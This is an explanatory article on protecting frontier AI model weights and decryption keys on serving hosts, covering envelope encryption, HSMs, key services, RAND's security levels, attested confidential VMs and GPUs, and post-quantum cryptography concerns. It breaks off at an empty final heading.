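# Protecting frontier model weights and serving keys against compromised hosts

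## How model weights are served and what a compromised host can do

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines, where its developer can't monitor it, enforce usage rules or shut it down. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

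Developers encrypt model weights in storage. The chips that run the model need the unencrypted numbers, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere between the disk and the chip, and they stay readable for as long as the model is answering requests. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* notes that weights are files that must be decrypted and deployed to be useful, and that they could be stolen if the infrastructure that keeps them online is compromised.

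A model is served from a host, a server with its own processor, memory, operating system and drivers. The host contains a group of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. A host is compromised when an attacker runs code on it with the privileges of an administrator, the operating system's kernel, or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

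*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, leaked permanently. The count is based on press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Engineers disagree about how to protect later models. Some would rely on hardware that holds the keys. Others prefer isolated environments that must prove what software they run before they receive a key. A third group wants accelerators that do not trust the host, combined with a limit on how much data may leave.

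### Keys, key services and enclaves

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. A common key length is 256 bits (32 bytes), which allows 2^256 (about 10^77) possible keys, too many to try one by one. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for very large files, so developers use it on model weights. The key that encrypts the weight files is called the data key.

The data key also needs protection. The standard method, called envelope encryption, is to encrypt it with a second key, the wrapping key, and store the encrypted data key beside the weight files. The wrapping key only has to process 32 bytes at a time, so it can be kept in a hardware security module (HSM), which would be far too slow to process the weights themselves. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys on request without revealing them. A key service (often KMS, for key management service)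 manages wrapping keys, frequently using HSMs, and unwraps data keys for the callers that its policy allows.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, reading the weights depends on having authorization under the service's policy rather than on knowing the key. This improves security because a developer can log and revoke an authorization but can't take back a stolen key. However, anyone who controls an authorized machine or can rewrite the policy can read the weights without knowing the wrapping key.

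An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. It is designed to keep even the kernel from reading its memory, and it disables debugging tools inside. Some enclaves hold a single program and others a whole virtual machine. Enclaves also support attestation, in which the hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the software in the enclave and signs them with its own key. A remote party can then check what is running before trusting the machine with anything, such as a data key. An ordinary deployment has no enclave.

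### From storage to GPU memory

When training ends, the weights are unencrypted, either on the training cluster or in the developer's own storage. Before putting the model into service, the developer generates a data key, encrypts the weights with it, and uploads the encrypted files to cloud storage. The unencrypted originals remain a risk until they are destroyed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a surviving copy may be easier to steal than the encrypted files, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one way an attacker could obtain the weights.

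Encrypted weights in storage are about as safe as their data key. A storage administrator, a cloud company employee or an intruder who copies every file gets only ciphertext, which is unreadable without that key. Developers can therefore reasonably protect the encrypted weights less strictly than the machines that decrypt them.

When a serving machine starts up, it fetches the encrypted weight files over the network. The connection normally adds its own encryption (TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages), so the files are encrypted twice in transit. The machine also sends the wrapped data key to the key service and identifies itself with a credential. The service checks its policy, unwraps the data key and returns it. The host's memory then holds the unencrypted data key and, usually, the unencrypted credential. Both are serving keys, meaning anything a serving machine uses to unlock weights.

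Next the inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests, decrypts the files. The decrypted weights pass through host memory, often in pieces. In an ordinary deployment, the inference server can read them there, and so can any process with administrator rights, the kernel, and the hypervisor if there is one. Cloud company staff who control the hypervisor may be able to read them too. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its own operators no access, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has checked this claim, but add that such claims are generally hard for outsiders to verify. If the people running the service keep a decrypted copy on a local disk to speed up restarts, anyone who can read that disk can also read the weights.

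The host then copies the weights over the PCIe bus, an internal connection, into GPU memory, the fast memory attached to each accelerator. This traffic is unencrypted by default, so a device on the bus could read it. Large models usually need several accelerators connected by fast links. Those links should be examined separately, and the white paper explicitly excludes them.

The weights stay readable in GPU memory for as long as the server is up, which may be weeks, because the accelerator reads them again each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). The host's driver put them there and by default can read them back. Accelerators also have debugging and measurement features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, that can expose the data on the chip unless someone disables them. The data key is needed only until loading ends, and the program can erase it then, but erasing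 it doesn't protect the weights already in GPU memory.

### Why encryption lapses during use

Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* uses the standard distinction between data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use. Encryption protects data well on the disk and the network. It lapses during use because a chip needs a weight's value to multiply an input by it, so the chip's working memory has to hold that value.

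Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. If it were practical for AI inference, a developer could rent servers from people it did not trust, and a compromised host would expose only ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that such methods had not matured enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, and they treat full decryption as a requirement.

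A dense model uses every weight for every token, and each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model with a trillion weights therefore performs about two trillion operations to produce a single token. Homomorphic schemes require many times more computation for each of those operations, which makes the customer wait longer for an answer.

### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

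A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. In 2024, RAND also assumed that weights would reach terabytes, and treated their size as an advantage for the defender because such a large copy is easier to notice or block. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. A thief who has to stay at one megabit per second to avoid notice would need about 93 days.

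The data key is 32 bytes, about thirty billion times smaller than the weights. It fits in one network packet and can be written down as 64 hexadecimal characters. Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic will not stop an attacker from sending it out.

A thief who has the key also needs the ciphertext, which is as large as the plaintext. The thief can get the ciphertext at another time and from another place, such as cloud storage or a backup, which people may guard less closely because everything in it is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for the risk that a thief takes encrypted weights and keeps them until there is a way to decrypt them. A breakthrough in code-breaking or a quantum computer might provide one. A later compromise of the key service would work just as well and seems less far-fetched.

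An attacker who steals the key and a stored copy of the encrypted weights can therefore recover the weights without stealing the plaintext. Monitoring only the traffic that leaves the serving machines works only if nobody has already copied the encrypted files from somewhere else. Re-encrypting the weights under a new data key after the theft doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy.

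### What an attacker gains from each foothold

Copying the weights is the worst outcome for the developer because nobody can undo it. To run the model, the thief still needs hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the computation), but RAND regarded neither as much of an obstacle. In 2024 it put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and it thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Copying a key can lead to the same outcome, but the thief must first use the key to get the weights.

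Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can revoke the credential and, until then, log and filter the requests that pass through its servers. In April 2026, according to the newsletter analysis *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had provided to a contractor. However, someone who can send a model enough queries can use the answers to reconstruct part of it or train an imitation. RAND includes both methods among its attacks but rates them as hard for all but the strongest states.

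How much of this an intruder can do depends on the access they gain. An unprivileged user process, meaning a program running under an ordinary account on the host, gives them the least. The operating system keeps the memory of different programs separate, so the intruder cannot read weights or keys that belong to another account. They may be able to send requests to the model if the inference server does not authenticate requests. This access is mainly useful as a starting point for gaining higher privileges.

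Control of the inference server gives an attacker far more, and it does not require administrator rights. The server requests the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, so code running inside it has the same access and can also read customers' prompts and the model's answers. The server is also exposed to attack because it processes input from strangers and depends on a large stack of machine-learning software. Running it in an enclave does not remove the problem, because a flaw in the server would then be inside the enclave too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list input-parsing errors in an enclave's program as one way an attacker could run code there.

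An intruder in the kernel can read the memory of every process on that system, command the driver that manages GPU memory, and pose as the inference server to the key service. Logs that the host keeps about itself are worth little as evidence, because the kernel can alter them. Purely software defences are also weak against this intruder, because one kernel module can disable or bypass another, so the white paper recommends hardware isolation.

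The hypervisor runs one layer lower and controls the memory of every virtual machine on the server. Security software inside a virtual machine can detect little of what the hypervisor does. When several customers share a physical server, a flaw that lets one of them break out into the hypervisor can expose the others.

An intruder with an administrator's cloud account may never need to touch the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's main cloud account. That account can locate the encrypted weights and edit the policy that decides who may decrypt them, so the attacker can grant themselves permission and steal the weights without defeating the cipher or the HSM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic extend this risk to anyone who can edit the policy, even if it doesn't currently let them decrypt anything.

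An attacker with physical access can steal a drive, but it is of little use without a key because the disks hold ciphertext (unless somebody has left a decrypted copy on them). The readable data is in the parts that are active while the power is on, such as the memory modules and the bus between processor and accelerator. Memory chips also keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off. The white paper lists attacks that exploit this, known as cold boot attacks, among the risks to enclaves, so they threaten an ordinary host as well.

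### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference for how likely such attacks are to succeed. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists. They identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and bribed employees to a military force seizing the building. They sorted attackers into five classes by the scale of a single operation, then estimated the chance that one operation in each class could carry out each attack. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which a system reaches when it can probably withstand attackers of that class. The study defines SL5 more cautiously, as the level at which one could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most such operations.

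The table lists the classes with three of the estimates relevant to serving machines. "Escalation" means expanding limited access into greater access, "ML stack" means finding existing flaws in the machine-learning software, and "secure hardware" means penetrating physical hardware security.

| Attacker, with the scale of one operation | Level | Escalation | ML stack | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
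| Amateur: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 20–40% | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| Professional opportunist: one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 40–60% | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| Crime syndicate: ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | SL3 | over 80% | 60–80% | up to 20% |
| Leading state-sponsored group, standard operation: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | over 80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
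| Most capable state, top priority: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | over 80% | over 80% | 40–60% |

On these figures, a criminal syndicate with unprivileged access to a host can gain privileged access with little delay. A defender who finds an intruder's unprivileged process on a serving machine is better off treating the whole host as compromised. Tamper-resistant hardware holds up much better, which is much of the appeal of storing keys in it.

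This comparison makes the hardware look somewhat better than it is. RAND asked its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), except that when an attack targeted a particular defence, they were to assume the company had it. A laboratory with a serious security team should therefore do better than the escalation figures suggest. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief didn't obtain them.

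These scores are expert judgements from 2024, not measurements. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the researchers call the result a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts disagreed most about state capabilities, physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use or emissions). The researchers give several reasons why the scores may be too low. For example, many of the national security experts consulted said that most of the advanced state operations they knew of never became public. The researchers also flagged the ML-stack estimate as one that could change very rapidly, and it is now more than two years old.

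RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level. SL2 includes keeping all keys in a key management system. SL4 adds confidential computing (running the model inside enclaves) where it is available, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement, a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is better evidence of which measures are in place than of which attackers they would stop.

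The levels have nonetheless become common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts the term in a first attempt at a detailed standard for AI data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can be disclosed in a short conversation.

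## The case for keeping keys in security modules and key services

RAND's experts rated tamper-resistant hardware a much harder target than the operating system or the machine-learning software on a serving machine. Engineers who favour key-holding hardware therefore keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module (HSM) and route every use of it through a key service that checks the caller's identity.

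Malware that takes over a server can copy anything in that server's memory. A wrapping key inside an HSM never enters that memory, so an intruder can at most ask the HSM to use the key. Each request has to pass a policy check and leaves a log entry, and the developer can withdraw the caller's permission at any time. The developer can then focus on guarding a few devices instead of every disk and backup that holds a copy of the weights. HSMs are also a mature technology. Banks use them to check card PINs, and the companies that issue website certificates use them to sign those certificates.

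Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a good key service never leaks its keys and offers callers only a few operations, such as "decrypt", so the developer has less key-handling code that could contain mistakes. Much of this is already standard advice. RAND's list of security controls for model weights includes encryption in storage and in transit, hardware-based encryption of stored weights, and access by role and privilege.

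### Envelope encryption in operation

When a model is ready for release, the developer's release system requests a new data key from the key service. The HSM generates 256 random bits, encrypts them under the wrapping key, and returns both plain and wrapped copies of the data key. The release system encrypts the weight files with the plain copy and then erases that copy. The usual cipher is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), often in GCM mode, which attaches a short tag to each piece of data. If anyone alters the file, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

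The release system stores the wrapped data key beside the weight files, with an identifier for the wrapping key. The wrapped data key doesn't need to be secret, because only the hardware security module (HSM) can unwrap it.

A serving machine's request to unwrap a data key usually includes a label, such as the model's name and version. The HSM used the model's label in wrapping the key, so unwrapping fails if the label in the request is different. A machine with permission to load a small model therefore can't get a larger model's key by submitting the wrapped key under the small model's label.

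The service then checks the caller, operation and label against its policy. A tight policy lets the serving machines unwrap only the key for one model, and the release system create new keys but not unwrap old ones. It can also require proof of the software the machine is running. If the request passes, the HSM unwraps the data key and the service returns it over an encrypted connection. The log entry records the time, caller, wrapping key, label and result, including any refusal.

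Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption so that the developer can trace illicit ones. The log is short enough to be useful, because a host needs the data key only when it loads the model. If 500 hosts each restarted once a week, the log would gain about 500 entries a week, and the developer could match each entry to a planned restart.

The data key still leaves the hardware security module (HSM), and the HSM can't control the weights once they reach the GPU. An intruder who is already on the host when it loads the model can copy the data key from memory, and the log will contain only an ordinary, approved request. So the claim that keys never leave dedicated hardware is true only of the wrapping key. The HSM still limits the damage, because the intruder gets only that data key and whatever else the host's credential can unwrap. A developer can limit the damage further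 by giving each model version its own data key and each group of hosts its own credential.

### What HSM certification tests

Buyers judge HSMs largely by FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard for devices and software that perform cryptography. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the hardware and firmware, and a government programme reviews the results. The standard has four levels:

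- Level 1 requires correctly working, approved algorithms and has little to say about physical security. Ordinary software can qualify.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and requires operators to log in under a role.
- Level 3 requires each operator to log in individually, and the device must erase its secrets when someone opens its covers.
- Level 4 surrounds the device with a layer that detects intrusion from any direction, and requires operators to use more than one proof of identity.

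The large cloud companies advertise the HSMs behind their key services as Level 3. These levels are unrelated to RAND's scale, so a Level 4 device does not make a system SL4.

The certifying laboratory examines the device, but not the developer's access policy, the people who can change it, or the security of the machines that send requests. A certified HSM will still unwrap a data key for a thief who holds a valid credential. The standard has a category for leaks through power use, timing or emissions, but NIST, the US standards institute, had not approved any test measures for it when the standard came into use. Certification can also delay repairs because new firmware counts as a new version, and an owner may have to choose for a while between the patched version and the certified one.

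Certification is therefore good evidence that a device will resist someone who steals it or opens it with ordinary tools. RAND's estimates for the most capable states suggest that it is much weaker evidence that the device will resist a state laboratory.

### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare a key service run by the cloud provider, one on the model owner's machine, and one inside the enclave that runs the model.

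The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient. It is close to the storage and the serving machines, and some versions can already restrict decryption to an approved enclave. But the developer has to trust both the provider and its own account there. Attackers who compromise either can decrypt the weights.

A developer can instead run the key service on its own premises or with a different cloud company. An attacker who takes over the main cloud account then gets the encrypted weights but needs a second break-in somewhere else to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this separation eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the key service's policy. That seems too strong, because anyone who steals an administrator's access to the service can still edit its policy.

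A developer that replaces a cloud key service with its own has to secure a connection across an outside network, protect the wrapping keys itself, and write code that checks attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the last two may be challenging to engineer. A small team could easily build something less secure than the cloud service.

When the key service runs inside the enclave, the key is created there and never leaves, so no outside connection needs protection. This design is awkward to build because some enclaves have no storage that survives a restart and no confidential source of random numbers that could reproduce the same key. A developer can keep one enclave running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure could then destroy the only copy.

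Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring an enclave to generate and store the encryption key. This is awkward for the case for hardware security modules. At the levels meant for state attackers, the key moves from a dedicated device into a protected area of a general-purpose processor, where it depends on the same isolation as the weights.

### A stolen administrator account

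A stolen administrator account is the clearest risk of using the cloud provider's key service. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, the developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's storage and its wrapping key in Amazon's key service. An attacker then edits the key policy to gain permission to decrypt.

The attack in this example works because one account controls both the files and the rule about who may read them. Nothing malfunctions, and the log records a request that the policy allowed.

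The log should at least record the policy change and the unusual caller, provided the developer keeps it where the stolen account can't be used to alter it. An alert may still come too late, because a thief can copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. A thief who has already copied the encrypted files needs only one successful request to the key service.

Dual authorization, where two people must approve a sensitive action, addresses the cause more directly. HSM makers have long offered a version of it for managing the device. For example, three of five officers may have to present their smart cards before the HSM will back up its keys. In the Amazon example, if the policy edit takes effect only after a second person approves it from a separate account, the attacker can find and copy the encrypted weights but can't decrypt them.

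Dual authorization fails if the administrator can switch off the approval rule, or create a second account and approve the change alone. The rule therefore has to be kept somewhere the everyday administrator can't access. Deleting a wrapping key should also need two approvals, since every file that depends on it would become unreadable. Dual authorization is less practical for ordinary unwrap requests, because hosts start at all hours and often automatically.

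### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers could keep the key service disconnected and bring it online only when a host has to decrypt the weights. This approach, which they call "controlled availability", suits inference because hosts rarely need the key. A service online for one hour a day is unreachable 96% of the time. An attacker with a stolen credential has to wait for that hour, when staff can be watching.

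This arrangement reduces flexibility because a host that crashes outside the window stays down, and the developer can't add machines when demand rises. Operators might respond by keeping decrypted weights on local disks to speed up restarts, which would undo the benefit. The arrangement suits a restricted model on a small, steady group of machines much better than a consumer chatbot.

It also works best when the developer owns the key service and can physically unplug it. With a cloud provider's service, the developer can only disable the key, and an attacker with a stolen administrator account may be able to enable it again.

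### Key rotation and the limits of a cipher key

Rotating the wrapping key, or replacing it with a new one, takes little computation because the HSM only has to unwrap each 32-byte data key and wrap it again. This is worth doing if someone may have obtained the old wrapping key, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has the data key, because the weight files are still encrypted with that data key. Cloud services that rotate wrapping keys automatically also tend to keep the old ones so that older files remain readable.

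Rotating the data key means re-encrypting all the weights. At two gigabytes per second, one terabyte takes about eight minutes, and the developer then has to send the new files to every site. Rotation stops a thief who has the old data key but not yet the files, as long as the developer destroys every copy encrypted under the old key. Backups make that difficult, because RAND's controls include regular backups of the weights and a forgotten backup stays readable with the old key.

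Another common reason to rotate keys is that cryptographers limit how much data one key should encrypt. In AES-GCM, each piece of data needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. A piece can hold at most about 69 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 15. When software picks nonces at random, NIST allows 2^32 pieces (about 4.3 billion) per key, which keeps the chance of a repeat very small. With one-megabyte pieces, one key could encrypt a terabyte model about 4,300 times. Decryption doesn't count towards the limit, so hosts can load the same encrypted files as often as they like.

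Model developers are therefore unlikely to reach the limit. A repeated nonce is a more realistic danger. If the release system encrypts a model and a fine-tuned version of it under the same key, and numbers its nonces from zero both times, anyone with both encrypted files can cancel out the encryption and see which bits differ between the two models. Using a new data key for each version prevents this.

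### Harvest now, decrypt later

Even with good key management, a thief can copy encrypted files now and try to decrypt them later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 2026, lists this risk among the reasons to replace older cryptography.

The danger of someone stealing encrypted weights depends partly on how long the weights stay valuable. A model loses commercial value each time a better one appears, so a thief who has to wait ten years for a quantum computer to decrypt the files may gain little. However, a stolen key could let the thief decrypt them much sooner, and a model that can help with cyberattacks may remain dangerous after better models exist. Developers therefore have reason to monitor downloads of the encrypted files, even though the files are unreadable on their own.

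### The December 2026 statements on cryptography

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited quantum computing and, as a new reason, discoveries disclosed by frontier AI companies that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber director's office and the cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

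Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give an estimate of the resources an attack would require.

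Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the findings are. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the companies had not yet released their own statement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several unapproved methods, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. It also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

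The recommended remedy suggests that public-key cryptography is involved, because post-quantum standards replace public-key methods such as RSA. In these methods, anyone can encrypt a message or check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt or sign. They rely on mathematical operations that are hard to reverse, so a mathematical discovery can weaken them. AES has no comparable structure. Stern's (2026) slides on the NSA's approved quantum-resistant algorithms list AES-256 for general use, and even the best known quantum search would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the encrypted weight files remain safe, although neither company has said so explicitly.

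Other parts of the system depend more on public-key methods. The table shows what would happen if the older ones weakened.

| Part | Usual method | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | AES-256 | Remain unreadable without the data key |
| Wrapped data keys | AES, sometimes RSA | Those wrapped with RSA become readable |
| Delivery of the data key | Public-key exchange | Anyone who recorded the delivery can recover the data key |
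| Attestation | Public-key signatures | An attacker can pose as an approved enclave |
| HSM and accelerator firmware | Public-key signatures | An attacker can make altered firmware look genuine |

Key delivery is the step most exposed to harvesting. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave sends a temporary public key with its attestation. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key and returns it over TLS. Both layers of encryption normally rely on public-key methods. If those methods were later broken, someone who had recorded the exchange and copied the weight files could read the weights without accessing the HSM.

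A self-run key service reached over the internet is at a disadvantage because outsiders have the best chance of recording its traffic. They have less opportunity when the key service runs within the cloud provider's network, and a key service inside the enclave never sends the data key out of it.

A weakness in signatures works differently because a forged attestation can't change a past decision. The attacker needs a live key service that still accepts the old signatures, so the developer can prevent the attack by replacing those signatures in time. However, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and the signing keys built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some owners may have to replace the devices.

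Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Matishak and Martin report that the June executive order gives the most important government systems until 2030 to replace their key exchange and until 2031 to replace their signatures. Moving early protects future deliveries of data keys but not those already recorded, so models released before the change would remain exposed if whoever recorded their key deliveries also has their encrypted files.

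The security of the replacements is also somewhat uncertain. Two of the new standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice mathematics. A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that lowered its long-term confidence in this mathematics. Cryptographers quoted in the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* considered a practical attack very remote, and one of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended combining several systems. A data key protected by such a combination stays secret as long as one of the systems remains unbroken.

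The findings are also worth stealing. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of thieves stealing a new code-breaking method from the lab that discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

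## The case for releasing keys only to attested enclaves

A key service that checks only a credential will release the data key to anyone with that credential, including an intruder who copied it from a host. Attestation adds a condition that is much harder to fake. The service releases the data key only after a processor has signed a report of the software in an enclave, and it encrypts the key so that only that enclave can read it.

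Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker already controls everything in the serving system except the inside of the enclave. This includes every machine, even the host that runs the enclave, as well as the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The host still starts the enclave, fetches the encrypted files and relays messages, but it should never hold the data key or the weights in readable form.

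NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, has a commercial reason to promote the same approach. In its reference design, it proposes that frontier developers install their models in data centres their customers control. In a blog post, it describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for those developers.

RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 also support releasing keys only to attested enclaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the enclave must hold the encryption key, include protections against physical attacks, and run only prespecified, audited and signed code.

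### Measuring the virtual machine

The enclave in these designs is usually a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never has. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also detects attempts to corrupt, replay or rearrange that memory.

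Encryption alone isn't enough, because the host starts the virtual machine and could start one that contains spyware. The processor therefore measures the machine as it boots by computing a hash of its software. *Confidential Compute*, the cloud company Verda's guide to its AMD servers, describes this measurement as a SHA-384 hash of the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. Changing one byte in any of them changes the hash.

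This first hash does not cover programs that load later, such as the inference server. The measured software has to check them, for example by comparing the disk with a hash on the kernel's command line. Without that check, the host can alter those programs without changing the kernel.

The developer also has to prevent anyone from logging in to the approved machine and copying the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a minimal Linux system with remote login disabled and no administrator shell. This also locks out the developer's engineers, which makes faults harder to diagnose.

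### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Normally, a driver on the host controls the GPU, and the host can read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. The operator saves the mode setting in a small memory chip on the GPU, and it takes effect at the next reset. During start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

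The GPU then blocks most of the ways a host would manage it. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that confidential mode disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters. It also limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. A firewall on the PCIe bus stops the host from reading the protected region of GPU memory and most of the control registers, the small memory locations that software uses to configure the chip.

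The NVIDIA driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and the host has no NVIDIA driver. The driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which gives both the same secret without sending it over the bus. They derive all their encryption keys from that secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, lists 44 such keys. There are separate keys for different engines on the chip, directions of data transfer and privilege levels.

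### Attesting the processor and the GPU

A remote verifier now needs evidence about both chips. It first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the evidence has to include. Without one, an attacker could record a valid report and resend it later. The security firm Trail of Bits found this weakness when it audited Meta's Private Processing, an enclave service for WhatsApp. An attacker who had once extracted a key from an approved machine could have kept using that key with the old report. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

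The confidential virtual machine also generates a temporary, or ephemeral, pair of keys. It keeps the private key in its encrypted memory and asks the processor for a report that includes a hash of the public key. If m is the measurement of the software, n the nonce and P the public key, the report is in essence

Sign(m, h(n, P))

where h is a hash function and Sign is a signature with a key that belongs to that processor. On AMD's chips, the report also states the version of the processor's security firmware, which allows the verifier to reject versions with known flaws.

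The GPU supplies its own report with 64 measurement records covering its firmware and configuration. It signs them with a key derived from both a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture and measurements of the firmware. A chain of five certificates connects this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Gu and colleagues note that the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the driver provides some of the other certificates and could supply a false root if compromised.

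The verifier queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads the expected hashes for that driver and firmware from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report. In confidential mode the GPU accepts no work until someone marks it as ready, which is supposed to happen only after these checks succeed.

### Releasing the data key

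NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists several reasons the verifier should reject a request, including old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state. If the evidence passes, a key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. The key service, wherever the developer runs it, then unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key P and sends it to the virtual machine.

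All of these messages pass through the host. A compromised host can copy the reply, but it can't decrypt the data key without the private key, which is in the enclave's encrypted memory. If the host replaces P with its own public key, that key won't match the hash in the signed report, so the key service will refuse the request.

The enclave's public key has to be part of the attestation report. If the enclave sent the key separately, a compromised host could attach its own public key to a genuine report. The service would then verify the report and send back a data key that the host could read.

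An intruder in the host's kernel can still pose as the inference server by presenting its stolen credential, but the key service will refuse the request without an attestation report from an approved enclave. To get the data key, the intruder has to break into an enclave, forge a report or change the key service's policy.

### Moving the weights to the GPU

Once the virtual machine has the data key in memory, it requests the encrypted weight files from programs on the host and decrypts them inside the enclave. The processor blocks outside devices from the machine's private memory, so the GPU can't read the weights there. Instead, the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the keys it shares with the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from the buffer and decrypts it into its protected region.

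The host can read and alter the bounce buffer, but the driver and GPU encrypt the data in it using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The host therefore sees only ciphertext, and any data it alters fails the authentication tag check. The driver and GPU also keep matching counts of the messages they exchange and use the count in the encryption. If the host replays an old message, the counts no longer match and decryption fails.

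Bounce buffers slow transfers because the processor has to encrypt and copy all the data. Blackwell GPUs also support a direct encrypted connection based on the industry standards TDISP and IDE. This removes the extra copy, but the processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them have to support it. When the virtual machine shuts down, a reset wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the shared keys.

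### What the host can still see

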